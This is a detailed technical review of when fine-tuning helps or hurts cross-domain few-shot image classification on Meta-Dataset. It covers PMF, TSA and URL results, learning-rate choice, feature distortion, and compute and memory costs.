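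PMF chose a learning rate for each dataset, and zero was one of the options, so it could keep the network frozen wherever fine-tuning seemed harmful. Someone could therefore expect these gains if they had a few labelled tasks from the new domain for choosing the learning rate. Using a single learning rate for every dataset recovers less accuracy.

The gain from fine-tuning did not depend much on the backbone. After ImageNet-only training, the ten-dataset average rose by 9.2 points with a 50-layer residual network and by 10.2 with a larger vision transformer. All three backbones were pre-trained with DINO, without labels, on the full set of ImageNet images, so even the "in-domain" ImageNet tasks contain images used in pre-training.

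The PMF paper's multi-domain scores for the prototypical network are unreliable as printed because they are shifted one column to the right. The VGG Flower score of 86.85% therefore appears under Traffic Signs, where the correct score, from Triantafillou and colleagues, is 46.48%. The error makes a frozen network seem to do nearly as well on Traffic Signs as a fine-tuned one.

### The datasets that gain most

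Li and colleagues also measured the effect of fine-tuning after ImageNet-only training by adding TSA's adapters and final linear map to an ordinary 18-layer network. The table compares the resulting gains with PMF's and with the difference between the two 2019 baselines.

| Dataset | Finetune minus k-NN | PMF gain | TSA gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Signs | +22.2 | +34.1 | +35.1 |
| Omniglot | +23.8 | +23.8 | +10.8 |
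| Aircraft | +21.9 | +16.3 | +22.7 |
| Quick Draw | +10.5 | +9.7 | +13.7 |
| MSCOCO | +4.5 | +5.2 | +5.5 |
| Textures | +2.7 | +2.4 | +4.3 |
| Birds | +7.2 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| VGG Flower | +2.4 | 0.0 | +3.9 |
| Fungi | +2.0 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Average of these nine | +10.8 | +10.2 | +11.4 |
| ImageNet (in-domain) | +4.8 | 0.0 | +3.7 |

The same four datasets lead in all three columns, although the networks, heads and fine-tuning methods differ. The averages agree closely partly by luck, since each column has a different starting point.

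The best learning rates follow the same pattern. *P>M>F pipeline for few-shot learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the code repository for PMF, lists the rates for a later set of trained networks. After ImageNet-only training, the highest rate, 0.01, was best only for Traffic Signs, Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw. After multi-domain training, it was best only for Traffic Signs, and the best rate for Omniglot and Quick Draw fell to 0.0001. The best rate for Fungi was zero in both cases.

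Distance from ImageNet explains some of the differences in gain between datasets. Traffic Signs has the largest measured shift and the largest gain in two of the three columns, while Fungi and MSCOCO have the smallest shifts and gain little. But Birds has nearly the same measured shift as Omniglot and gains far less, and Aircraft gains a lot despite a modest shift.

Fine-tuning also has less accuracy to recover when the frozen network already does well. PMF's transformer scored 94.6% on VGG Flower and 85.0% on Birds before any fine-tuning. High frozen accuracy can't be what limits fine-tuning on Fungi, where the frozen network scored only 54.8%.

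Fine-tuning also recovers less accuracy when the earlier training included related data. On MNIST's digits, the adapters and linear map added 15.8 points after ImageNet-only training, but only 2.5 after ordinary multi-domain training, which includes Omniglot's characters.

### How much of the gap closes

The frozen multi-domain network is a reference for judging how complete the recovery is, because its backbone was trained on other classes from the same dataset, such as Omniglot. The table compares its accuracy with PMF's results after ImageNet-only training, for the five datasets where multi-domain training clearly helped the frozen network.

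| Dataset | ImageNet-only, frozen | ImageNet-only, fine-tuned | Multi-domain, frozen | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 56.9 | 80.7 | 91.8 | 68% |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 76.8 | 88.3 | 58% |
| Quick Draw | 61.5 | 71.3 | 79.2 | 55% |
| Birds | 85.0 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 0% |
| Fungi | 54.8 | 54.8 | 74.2 | 0% |

For characters, aircraft and drawings, fine-tuning on at most 500 support images can therefore replace over half the benefit of multi-domain training. It had no comparable effect for mushrooms. Fungi has 994 training classes, and learning to tell that many species apart may take more examples than one task supplies. A different fine-tuning method might also recover some accuracy, since TSA's adapters gained 3.1 points on Fungi.

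Traffic Signs has no training classes, so the same comparison is impossible. Multi-domain training, which adds seven datasets to ImageNet, made almost no difference to its accuracy. Frozen features scored 54.2% with ImageNet-only training and 54.4% with multi-domain training, and fine-tuning raised these scores to 88.3% and 88.9%.

### Adapters against a final linear map

Some of the gain doesn't require changing the backbone. URL, an earlier method by the same team, trains only the final linear map that TSA also uses. It matches TSA's in-domain average of 80.4% but averages 7.5 points lower out-of-domain, and that gap varies greatly between datasets.

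| Dataset | Frozen | URL | TSA | Added by linear map | Added by adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Signs | 49.8 | 63.3 | 82.8 | +13.5 | +19.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 82.9 | +3.6 | +8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 70.4 | +4.4 | +6.9 |
| MNIST | 91.1 | 94.7 | 96.7 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| MSCOCO | 54.1 | 57.3 | 57.6 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Average | 64.9 | 70.6 | 78.1 | +5.7 | +7.5 |

Traffic Signs accounts for 19.5 of the 37.4 points (52%) that the adapters added across the five datasets. Without it, the average gain over URL would be 4.5 points instead of 7.5. On MSCOCO, the linear map produced nearly all of the gain, probably because the backbone already extracts suitable features from photographs of ordinary objects, and these only have to be weighted differently.

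The adapters changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on seven of the eight in-domain datasets. On the eighth, Fungi, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.3%.

The measured gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on the classifier used with the frozen network. On Traffic Signs, the frozen network scores 49.8% with the nearest-centroid rule, so TSA's full gain is 33 points. A support vector machine, also a standard classifier, scored 65.7% on the same features, which reduces the gain to 17.1 points. A large part of the improvement credited to fine-tuning on road signs therefore comes from the baseline's poor classifier head. In *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025) note that methods that tune the backbone have generally had the strongest cross-domain results, but they report similar accuracy from a more elaborate head on frozen features.

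The CIFAR gains seem to depend on the backbone. After ImageNet-only training, adaptation added 14.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 on CIFAR-100 with the 18-layer network, but only 3.0 and 3.5 with a 34-layer one. Li and colleagues trained the 34-layer network on larger images and randomly reduced their resolution. CIFAR's images are very small, so training on low-resolution images may have already removed much of the domain shift. The 34-layer network still gained 26.9 points on Traffic Signs.

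The gains also shrink when there are fewer labelled images. These are the differences between TSA and URL on three kinds of task:

| Dataset | Standard tasks | Five images per class | One image per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Signs | +19.5 | +14.8 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | +8.7 | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | +6.9 | +7.1 | +1.9 |
| MNIST | +2.0 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| MSCOCO | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Average | +7.5 | +6.1 | +0.9 |

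Fine-tuning achieved most of its gain with five images per class, but not with one. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that the Finetune baseline improved faster than prototypical networks as the number of images per class rose. The main results on Meta-Dataset therefore describe tasks with fairly many labeled images.

### Can the Traffic Signs gain be trusted?

The shuffling fault probably did not produce TSA's gain on Traffic Signs, because Li and colleagues used shuffled images in both of their evaluations. TSA led URL on this dataset by 19.5 points in the first and 20.2 in the second.

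PMF reads the benchmark's data with its own PyTorch code, so its results need a separate check. Two comparisons suggest that they are sound. PMF's frozen network scored only 54% on road signs, whereas the fault lifted frozen methods such as SUR to about 70%. Its fine-tuned score of 88.9% is also close to the 86.1% that Li and colleagues obtained from full fine-tuning on shuffled images.

Shuffling leaves a subtler problem, because the dataset still contains 30 video frames of each physical sign. An average class has about 1,160 images, and so about 39 different signs. If a task draws 20 support images at random from such a class, a query image has roughly a 40% chance of showing the same physical sign as at least one of them. The network can then classify the query correctly by recognising that sign and its surroundings, without learning the general class.

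When Li and colleagues tried k-NN on their frozen multi-domain features, it beat the nearest-centroid rule by 7.1 points on Traffic Signs but was worse or about equal on the other twelve datasets. This hints that the Traffic Signs support set often contains another frame of the same sign as the query, since matching to one very similar photograph should then work unusually well. Classes that form several separate clusters could produce the same result, however.

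Repeated signs probably don't explain most of the gain. With five support images from the same average class, the chance of a repeat falls to about 12%, but the adapters added 14.8 points. A better test would keep all the frames of each physical sign together, in either the support set or the query set.

### What an average over a few datasets can support

The margin of error on a Meta-Dataset score, usually about one point, reflects how precisely the experiment measured accuracy on one dataset. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with different datasets, which is the larger uncertainty for anyone with a new kind of image.

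A rough calculation shows how large. Suppose the $D$ test datasets were a random sample of the datasets someone might care about. With a mean gain of $\bar\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between datasets, a 95% confidence interval for the typical gain is

$$\bar\Delta \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is large when $D$ is small.

| Comparison | Datasets | Mean gain | 95% interval |
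|---|---|---|---|
| PMF against frozen, ImageNet-only | 9 | 10.2 | 0.8 to 19.5 |
| TSA against URL, multi-domain | 5 | 7.5 | −1.9 to 16.9 |
| PMF against frozen, multi-domain | 2 | 20.0 | −164 to 204 |

The last interval includes impossible values, since accuracy can't change by more than 100 points. Its width shows that averaging the gains on Traffic Signs (+34.5) and MSCOCO (+5.5) gives almost no evidence about a third dataset. The other intervals are rough, because these datasets aren't a random sample and the gains are badly skewed. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also so alike that the five datasets provide roughly as much independent evidence as four.

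Across PMF's nine out-of-domain datasets, the median gain from fine-tuning is 5.2 points, about half the mean, and the median is a better guide to a typical case. Several experiments found a large gain on road signs and a small one on MSCOCO, so the evidence supports these more specific claims.

Small differences between methods need even more caution. When Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation, URL's score on MSCOCO fell from 57.3% to 54.0%, although the method had not changed. This 3.3-point drop is far larger than the 0.3 points that the adapters had added on MSCOCO in the first evaluation.

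Recent results from other benchmarks are less favourable to fine-tuning. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) tested images of crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a few-shot network called FRN, especially where the domain gap was very large. In *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PMF averaged 50.9% on the same four kinds of images with one labelled example per class. Six other methods with DINO transformers scored between 51.2% and 54.6%. These scores compare whole methods, so we can't tell from them whether fine-tuning itself hurt PMF. But skin lesions and chest X-rays are further from ImageNet than road signs are, and a large domain shift doesn't guarantee a large gain when labels are this scarce.

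## When does fine-tuning fail?

Fine-tuning does the most harm when the backbone's features already suit the task, because there is little accuracy to gain and a careless update can still degrade the features. Very small support sets and poorly chosen learning rates increase this risk. Researchers have usually blamed overfitting, but several early failures probably had other causes.

### The first evidence of overfitting

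The original Meta-Dataset results seemed to confirm the worry that fine-tuning overfits small support sets. Triantafillou and colleagues plotted each method's precision against the number of support images per class. Precision for a class is the share of images the method assigns to that class that belong to it. Prototypical networks and Proto-MAML did best with very few images per class, where the Finetune baseline trailed, but they levelled off sooner than Finetune as the number of images grew.

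These curves are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. Proto-MAML also runs gradient descent on the support set, yet it did well with few images. Matching networks keep the backbone frozen, yet they did worse, as did Finetune. How the head is initialized may matter more. The two methods that did best with few images start from the class centroids, whereas Finetune starts with an untrained output layer.

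*Few and Fewer* (2024) repeated three of the benchmark's fine-tuning configurations on 5-way tasks with one image per class. The table gives the change in accuracy from the paper's baseline, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Output layer only, rate 0.001 | Whole network, rate 0.001 | Whole network, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | −29.1 | −3.2 | −21.2 |
| VGG Flower | −20.7 | +0.2 | −16.8 |
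| Birds | −18.0 | −19.3 | −25.5 |
| Aircraft | −12.2 | −3.6 | −6.6 |
| Fungi | −10.9 | −6.6 | −14.9 |
| Traffic Signs | −8.4 | −4.7 | −8.7 |
| MSCOCO | −4.5 | −5.4 | −9.1 |
| Textures | −3.7 | +0.7 | −6.3 |

The paper suggests overfitting as the likely cause, but the results don't fit that explanation well. A lower learning rate or fewer trainable weights should reduce overfitting, yet the lower rate did worse on all eight datasets, and training only the output layer did worse than training the whole network on six. With one image per class, a fully trained linear layer should roughly match the nearest-centroid rule, so drops of 20 or 30 points suggest that the output layer had not finished training.

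### Giving every method the same backbone

In 2023, Luo and colleagues identified two faults in the comparisons that had made fine-tuning look bad. First, the methods used different backbones. The TSA and eTT papers made this mismatch worse by comparing their own methods, which used strong backbones, with Finetune scores copied from the original benchmark. Second, researchers usually searched for a single learning rate for the whole network. The best rate for the backbone is typically much lower than the best rate for a new head, so any single rate is a poor compromise.

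Luo and colleagues gave every method the same backbones and searched for the two rates separately. Full fine-tuning then had the highest average accuracy with all 21 networks they tested, on 5-way tasks with one labelled image per class from the nine Meta-Dataset datasets other than ImageNet. It beat the nearest-centroid rule by 2.0 to 6.3 points, excluding two MAML networks whose normalisation layers give fine-tuning an unfair advantage.

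*Revisiting Fine-tuning for Few-shot Learning* (2019) had already suggested that fine-tuning the whole network could work. With five images per class, a 16-layer network scored 15.9 points lower on cross-domain tasks than on single-domain tasks. Fine-tuning the whole network cut that gap to 6.9 points.

The 2023 results were less favourable on mini-ImageNet, where the test classes resemble the training classes. Nine networks trained on mini-ImageNet, again leaving out MAML, appear in all of the results. Their average gains over the nearest-centroid rule help to separate the effect of domain shift from the effect of having more images:

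| Test tasks | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Meta-Dataset without ImageNet | +3.6 | +8.5 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy more when the domain shift was larger and when there were more images. In the least favourable case, with one image per class and little shift, it slightly lowered the accuracy of two of the nine networks.

Luo and colleagues chose the learning rates using labelled validation data. Traffic Signs has none, so for that dataset they averaged the best settings from the others. Someone with only five labelled images can't tune the learning rates this way. The results therefore show what fine-tuning can achieve with good settings, and a user should expect less from a first attempt.

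### How way and shot change the result

Luo and colleagues also measured how the advantage changes with the size of a task. They trained one backbone on mini-ImageNet and tested it on Quick Draw and on the ImageNet classes that mini-ImageNet leaves out. They varied the number of images per class with five classes and, separately, the number of classes with five images per class.

On 5-way ImageNet tasks, fine-tuning had no significant advantage with one or five images per class. Its advantage grew as they added either images or classes, and it was larger on Quick Draw. With $k$ images per class, the error of fine-tuning fell roughly as a power law:

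$$\text{error} \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Under such a law, each doubling of the number of images cuts the error by the same proportion, for example 29% if $b$ were 0.5.

The nearest-centroid rule and URL's linear map did well with one or five images, but then improved more slowly than a power law would predict. TSA's adapters also fell behind the power law on ImageNet, though not on Quick Draw. Luo and colleagues were surprised that logistic regression on frozen features did follow a power law. So when images are plentiful, part of fine-tuning's lead over the nearest-centroid rule may come from its trained head, and a better head on a frozen backbone could recover that part. However, logistic regression's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of classes grew.

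Fine-tuning's relative improvement over a prototypical network depended mainly on the total number of support images. Fine-tuning helped about as much with five classes of 20 images each as with 20 classes of five images each, both of which total 100 images. The number of images per class alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a task has enough data.

Support-set size alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning fails either. Omniglot tasks average only 88.5 support images, the fewest of Meta-Dataset's ten datasets, yet fine-tuning improved PMF's accuracy on them by almost 24 points when the model had been trained only on ImageNet.

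### The cost of a wrong learning rate

PMF's results show how much a poor learning rate can reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested PMF with one rate for all datasets and with a rate chosen for each. They report the overall and out-of-domain averages, from which the in-domain averages can be calculated.

| Training | Learning rate | All ten datasets | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
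| ImageNet-only | Frozen | 68.38 | 74.7 | 67.68 |
| ImageNet-only | 0.001 | 74.47 | 74.1 | 74.51 |
| ImageNet-only | 0.01 | 76.05 | 71.6 | 76.54 |
| ImageNet-only | Chosen per dataset | 77.53 | 74.7 | 77.85 |
| Multi-domain | Frozen | 78.43 | 84.1 | 55.71 |
| Multi-domain | 0.001 | 74.64 | 75.8 | 69.97 |
| Multi-domain | 0.01 | 76.09 | 76.8 | 73.26 |
| Multi-domain | Chosen per dataset | 83.13 | 85.0 | 75.72 |

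After multi-domain training, fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 raised out-of-domain accuracy by 17.6 points but lowered in-domain accuracy by 7.3 points, from 84.1% to 76.8%. The overall average fell by 2.3 points.

With a lower learning rate of 0.001, the network gained less accuracy out-of-domain and lost even more in-domain, and it isn't clear why.

Adapters show a milder version of the same pattern. In tasks with five images per class, Shi and colleagues added plain residual adapters to a frozen backbone as a baseline for their own method. Accuracy on Traffic Signs rose from 57.5% to 71.1%, but it fell on seven of the eight in-domain datasets, including from 49.4% to 46.3% on ImageNet. The in-domain average fell by 1.6 points. In the same paper's results, TSA, which uses similar adapters, has an in-domain average of 76.7%, about the same as the frozen backbone's 76.6%. The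 loss therefore seems to depend on the settings and design details.

### PMF's remedy and the labels it needs

Hu and colleagues instead use the five extra labelled tasks to choose each dataset's rate from options such as 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding harm. After multi-domain training, choosing the rate added a total of 70 points across the ten datasets compared with a fixed rate of 0.01, and 65 of those points came from in-domain datasets. On the two unfamiliar datasets, the fixed rate had already achieved 88% of the gain. A user who knows that a domain is unfamiliar may therefore lose little by using a standard rate, although this result is an average over only Traffic Signs and MSCOCO and may not hold for other datasets.

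The remedy uses labels from the target domain, and more of them than the few images per domain that Hu and colleagues describe. An average Traffic Signs task has about 421 support images and 240 query images, so five tasks contain about 3,300 labelled images if none repeat. A company that receives many tasks of one kind could reasonably label that many, but someone with a single support set could not. If that person did have extra labelled images of the same classes, adding them to the support set might work better.

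In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to few-shot research generally. They also question whether one learning rate suits every task from a dataset. They fine-tuned a small DINOv2 network on ten tasks from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with one image per class. Across these tasks, the best backbone rate ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005 and the best head rate from 0.01 to 0.2. In one task, changing the rates moved accuracy from around 20% to over 60%.

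Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found the best learning rate fairly stable within a domain. The two findings are compatible, because PMF's candidate rates are a factor of ten apart and its tasks usually have far more images. The best setting for a single one-shot task also depends partly on chance.

The choice of configuration affects accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. The 2026 paper compared nine configurations on 50 one-shot tasks per dataset. Average accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 71.0% on EuroSAT, but only from 60.5% to 61.9% on Aircraft.

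### Choosing settings from the support set alone

Cross-validation is the standard way to choose settings without extra data. It trains on part of the support set, tests on the rest and repeats this with different splits. With one image per class, there is nothing left to test on. With five images per class, five-fold cross-validation trains on only four of them, and the best settings for four may not be the best for five. Luo and colleagues found that cross-validation gave worse settings than a search over many tasks from the same dataset, especially with few images per class.

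*Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) reports more encouraging results from cross-validation with as few as four labelled images from the new domain. Accuracy was mostly within 10% of that obtained with a large validation set. A 10% loss may be acceptable when there is no alternative, but it could cancel the typical gain from fine-tuning.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) used five-fold cross-validation to set the regularisation strength of a logistic regression head, which noticeably improved the head's accuracy. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one image at a time, was the best way to choose between whole methods for each task. Using cross-validation to choose a regularisation strength is safer, because a bad choice can't damage a frozen backbone.

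FAD stops fine-tuning when support accuracy reaches 99%, which avoids unnecessary steps. Shi and colleagues still tune the learning rate for each domain, so this stopping rule replaces only part of the hyperparameter search. Support accuracy also measures how well the network fits the images it trained on, not how well it will classify new ones. With one image per class, the nearest-centroid rule reaches 100% support accuracy before training starts.

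The 2026 paper avoids choosing a single configuration by fine-tuning the network with several and combining their predictions. On EuroSAT, the nine configurations averaged 60.0%, while combining predictions across learning rates gave 70.2%, close to the best single configuration. On Aircraft, the combination reached 63.4%, better than any of the nine. This method needs no extra labels, but it requires a separate fine-tuning run for each configuration.

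Under this protocol, full fine-tuning did about as well as more elaborate methods, and Luo and colleagues saw no sign of the expected overfitting. They attribute this to fine-tuning making tiny changes to many weights, which leaves most of the pre-trained knowledge intact.

A simple way to limit changes to the backbone is to give it a very low learning rate. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) mostly uses a rate of 0.000001 for CLIP's backbone and 0.001 for its classifier. In a test with the classifier's rate fixed at 0.01, accuracy stayed high for backbone rates from 0.00000001 to 0.000001. At the lowest of these rates the backbone may hardly change, which would be safe on familiar images but could lose much of the gain from fine-tuning on road signs.

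### How a new head distorts good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a type of damage different from ordinary overfitting. When fine-tuning starts with a random head, the early errors come largely from the head, but gradient descent also changes the backbone to reduce them, even if the backbone's features were already good.

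They analyse a model in which both parts are linear. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^{\top}Bx$. For one training example with correct answer $y$, the squared error has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 2\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

Every update to $B$ is therefore a multiple of $v\,x^{\top}$ for some training input $x$. If an input $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $x^{\top}u = 0$ and its features $Bu$ never change. But the head changes to fit the altered features of the training inputs, so it can be wrong for inputs whose features stayed the same.

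A small example shows the effect. Suppose each input has two numbers and the correct answer is their sum, $x_1 + x_2$. The backbone's single feature already equals $x_1 + x_2$, so the ideal head multiplies it by 1. The only training example is (1, 0), with the answer 1. The correct answer for (0, 1) is also 1. The table shows where gradient descent ends with very small steps.

| What trains | Head starts at | Final feature | Final head | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
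|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, at the same rate | 0 | $1.27x_1 + x_2$ | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Both, at the same rate | 2 | $0.55x_1 + x_2$ | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Both, with the head's rate 100 times higher | 0 | $1.005x_1 + x_2$ | 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Head first, then both | 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every version fits the training example perfectly, but training both parts at the same rate spoils a perfect feature. Stopping early would not help, because the head in the second row rises from 0 to 0.79, which makes the prediction for (0, 1) too low throughout training.

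The last row shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to train the head with the backbone frozen and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head is already correct when the second stage begins, so no error remains to change the feature. They prove that this works in the linear model when the pre-trained features are perfect, but not when the features are flawed. In the fourth row, the head learns much faster than the backbone, which gives nearly the same result. This may be one reason separate learning rates helped so much in the 2023 comparison.

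Kumar and colleagues also tested the idea on real networks. They trained on six datasets and measured accuracy on images similar to the training data and on ten sets of images that differed from it, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches.

| What trains | Similar test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

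Full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone, even when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen using the shifted test images. Stopping too late therefore can't explain most of the gap.

Measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of similar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. As predicted, the features of shifted images moved less, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear model some features do not move at all. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

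### Does distortion explain few-shot failures?

These results don't transfer directly to few-shot tasks. Kumar and colleagues study a shift between the fine-tuning images and the test images. On Meta-Dataset, the support and query images come from the same dataset, and the shift is between the backbone's original training images and the new task. Their results on test images similar to the fine-tuning images are therefore the closer comparison, and full fine-tuning beat training the head alone on those images. Their training sets also had at least 20,000 images each, far more than a few-shot task provides.

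A small support set could also cause the same problem without any shift between support and query images. An 84-by-84 colour image contains 21,168 numbers, and 25 support images can span at most 25 directions in a space that large. Most of the variation among the query images may lie outside those directions. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point, and cite an earlier comparison in which training only the head could outperform fine-tuning when there were very few examples. In that comparison, fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

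Li and colleagues found that full fine-tuning worked much worse with a new linear output layer than with the nearest-centroid rule. Distortion could partly explain this gap, although such a layer is also harder to learn from a few images.

The theory also assumes that the pre-trained features are good. They often aren't for road signs, so changing them can help more than it hurts.

But a randomly initialised head can't explain why PMF loses accuracy in-domain at a fixed learning rate, because PMF's head has no weights to initialise. A sensible starting head removes one source of damage, but too many updates, or updates of the wrong size, can still harm good features.

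## What does fine-tuning cost in compute?

Fine-tuning a whole backbone on a support set typically takes 150 to 300 times as much computation as extracting features from the same images once. Training adapters throughout the backbone instead reduces the computation per step by only about a third, no matter how few weights the adapters contain. Fine-tuning happens once per task, so the extra computation hardly matters for a classifier that will label millions of images, but it can rule out fine-tuning on a phone or robot that must learn new classes within seconds.

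### Counting the operations

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Each multiplication, together with the addition that follows it, counts as one operation. Let $F$ be the number of operations needed to pass one image through the backbone.

A frozen method passes each of $N$ support images through the backbone once, which takes $NF$ operations, where $F$ is the number of operations per forward pass. The head adds little computation, even if it needs training, because the features never change and can stay in memory. For example, a 50-layer residual network needs about 4.1 billion operations per image, so extracting 2,048 features from each of 1,000 images in 100 classes takes about 4.1 trillion. Training a linear head on the stored features for 500 steps, with 128 images per step, adds less than 1%.

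Training the backbone costs more because every layer needs three calculations instead of one. Suppose a layer with weights $W$ turns its input $x$ into the output $y$, and write $g_y$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The calculations are

$$y = Wx, \qquad g_x = W^{\top} g_y, \qquad g_W = g_y\, x^{\top}$$

A training step involves three computations at each layer: the forward pass, the gradient passed back to the previous layer, and the gradient for the layer's own weights. All three take about the same number of operations, so if a forward pass takes $F$ operations per image, a backward pass takes about $2F$ and a full training step about $3F$. *TinyTrain* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports matching figures for MCUNet, a network small enough for cheap devices, with 22.5 million operations per image for the forward pass and 44.9 million for the backward pass.

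PMF uses twice as much compute per step, $6F$ per support image, because it backpropagates through both the original images and their altered copies. The table applies these formulas to a task with 400 support images, using PMF's small vision transformer and 50 steps. The final $F$ in each fine-tuning row is for recomputing the centroids after training.

| Method | Cost per support image | Cost for 400 images | Relative to frozen |
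|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | $F$ | $400F$ | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, one set of images per step | $50 \times 3F + F$ | $60{,}400F$ | 151 |
| PMF | $50 \times 6F + F$ | $120{,}400F$ | 301 |

Choosing the learning rate can take far more compute than fine-tuning on the task itself. If PMF tries three nonzero rates on each of its five extra tasks, the search takes 15 fine-tuning runs. PMF searches once per domain, so the extra compute is easy to justify for a hundred tasks from that domain but hard for one.

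The simplest way to save computation is to take fewer steps. With TSA, 20 steps instead of the usual 40 gave about 95% of the out-of-domain improvement.

### Why small adapters are not much cheaper

TSA trains about 13% as many weights as the backbone contains, but it needs far more than 13% of the computation of full fine-tuning. The gradient has to pass through every later layer to reach an adapter near the start of the network, so each frozen layer still needs the first two calculations above and skips only the third. This reduces the computation per step from $3F$ to $2F$, not counting the adapters.

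TSA's 1×1 adapters sit beside 3×3 convolutions and need about one-ninth as many operations. Training them requires all three calculations, which adds $3 \times F/9$, or about $0.33F$, and brings each step to about $2.33F$. This is only 22% less than full fine-tuning. Over 40 steps, TSA takes about $93F$ per support image, compared with $300F$ for PMF, mainly because it uses one set of images per step instead of two and takes fewer steps.

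Kwon and colleagues' operation counts show similar savings for TinyTL, another adapter method. The figures are in millions of operations per image, and the last column combines the forward and backward passes.

| Network | Forward pass | Backward pass, whole network | Backward pass, adapters only | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 22.5 | 44.9 | 26.4 | 27% |
| MobileNetV2 | 17.4 | 34.9 | 16.4 | 35% |
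| ProxylessNASNet | 19.2 | 38.4 | 17.8 | 36% |

The true savings are slightly smaller, because the forward column leaves out the adapters' own operations.

Putting adapters only near the end of the network saves much more compute, because the gradient can stop at the first adapter. The earlier layers also produce the same output at every step, so it can be stored and reused unless the method alters the images anew each time. If TSA adapted only the last block, and that block accounted for a quarter of the operations, compute would fall from about $93F$ to $24F$ per image. But accuracy would drop on unfamiliar images, by about 12 points on Traffic Signs.

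The number of trained weights matters more for storage than for compute. A small vision transformer has about 21 million weights, which take up 84 MB at four bytes each. A service that fully fine-tuned one for each of a million users would need to store 84 TB. LN-Tune changes only 19,200 weights per task, so the same service would need about 77 GB.

### Memory

Fine-tuning can run out of memory even when there is enough time to run it. Computing a layer's weight gradient $g_W = g_y x^{\top}$ requires the layer's input $x$ from the forward pass. Fine-tuning therefore has to store the inputs of all trainable layers, called *activations*, until the backward pass reaches those layers. A frozen method can discard each activation as soon as the next layer has used it.

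During fine-tuning, activations usually take up much more memory than weights. Kwon and colleagues calculate that fully fine-tuning MCUNet on batches of 100 images takes 906 MB. The network has only 0.46 million weights, so the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight would take up about 7 MB. Activations take up nearly all the rest, about 9 MB per image.

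Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* that activation memory grows in proportion to the number of images in memory and to the area of each image. Moving from 84-by-84 to 224-by-224 images multiplies it by about seven, and increasing the support set from 25 images to 400 multiplies it by 16.

Ordinary training avoids this growth by processing a few images at a time and adding up their gradients. That is harder with a nearest-centroid head because each image's loss depends on the centroids, which depend on the whole support set. In the example above, PMF would hold activations for 400 original images and 400 copies at once. Even MCUNet would need about 7 GB for that, and PMF's transformer is much larger.

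There are two common ways to reduce the memory. *Checkpointing* keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This can add a whole forward pass to each step, raising its compute from $3F$ to about $4F$. LITE, which Bronskill and colleagues developed for the same problem in meta-training, passes all $N$ support images forward but keeps activations for only $H$ of them, chosen at random. It multiplies their contribution to the gradient by $N/H$ to make up for the missing images.

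LITE's gradient is correct on average but noisier than the exact one. Bronskill and colleagues tested LITE with Simple CNAPs, a variant of CNAPs. With 84-by-84 images, keeping activations for 40 support images during meta-training gave 63.6% on MD-v2, while keeping them for the whole support set gave 68.4%. But storing fewer activations allowed them to train on 224-by-224 images with a single graphics processor, which raised accuracy to 73.9%.

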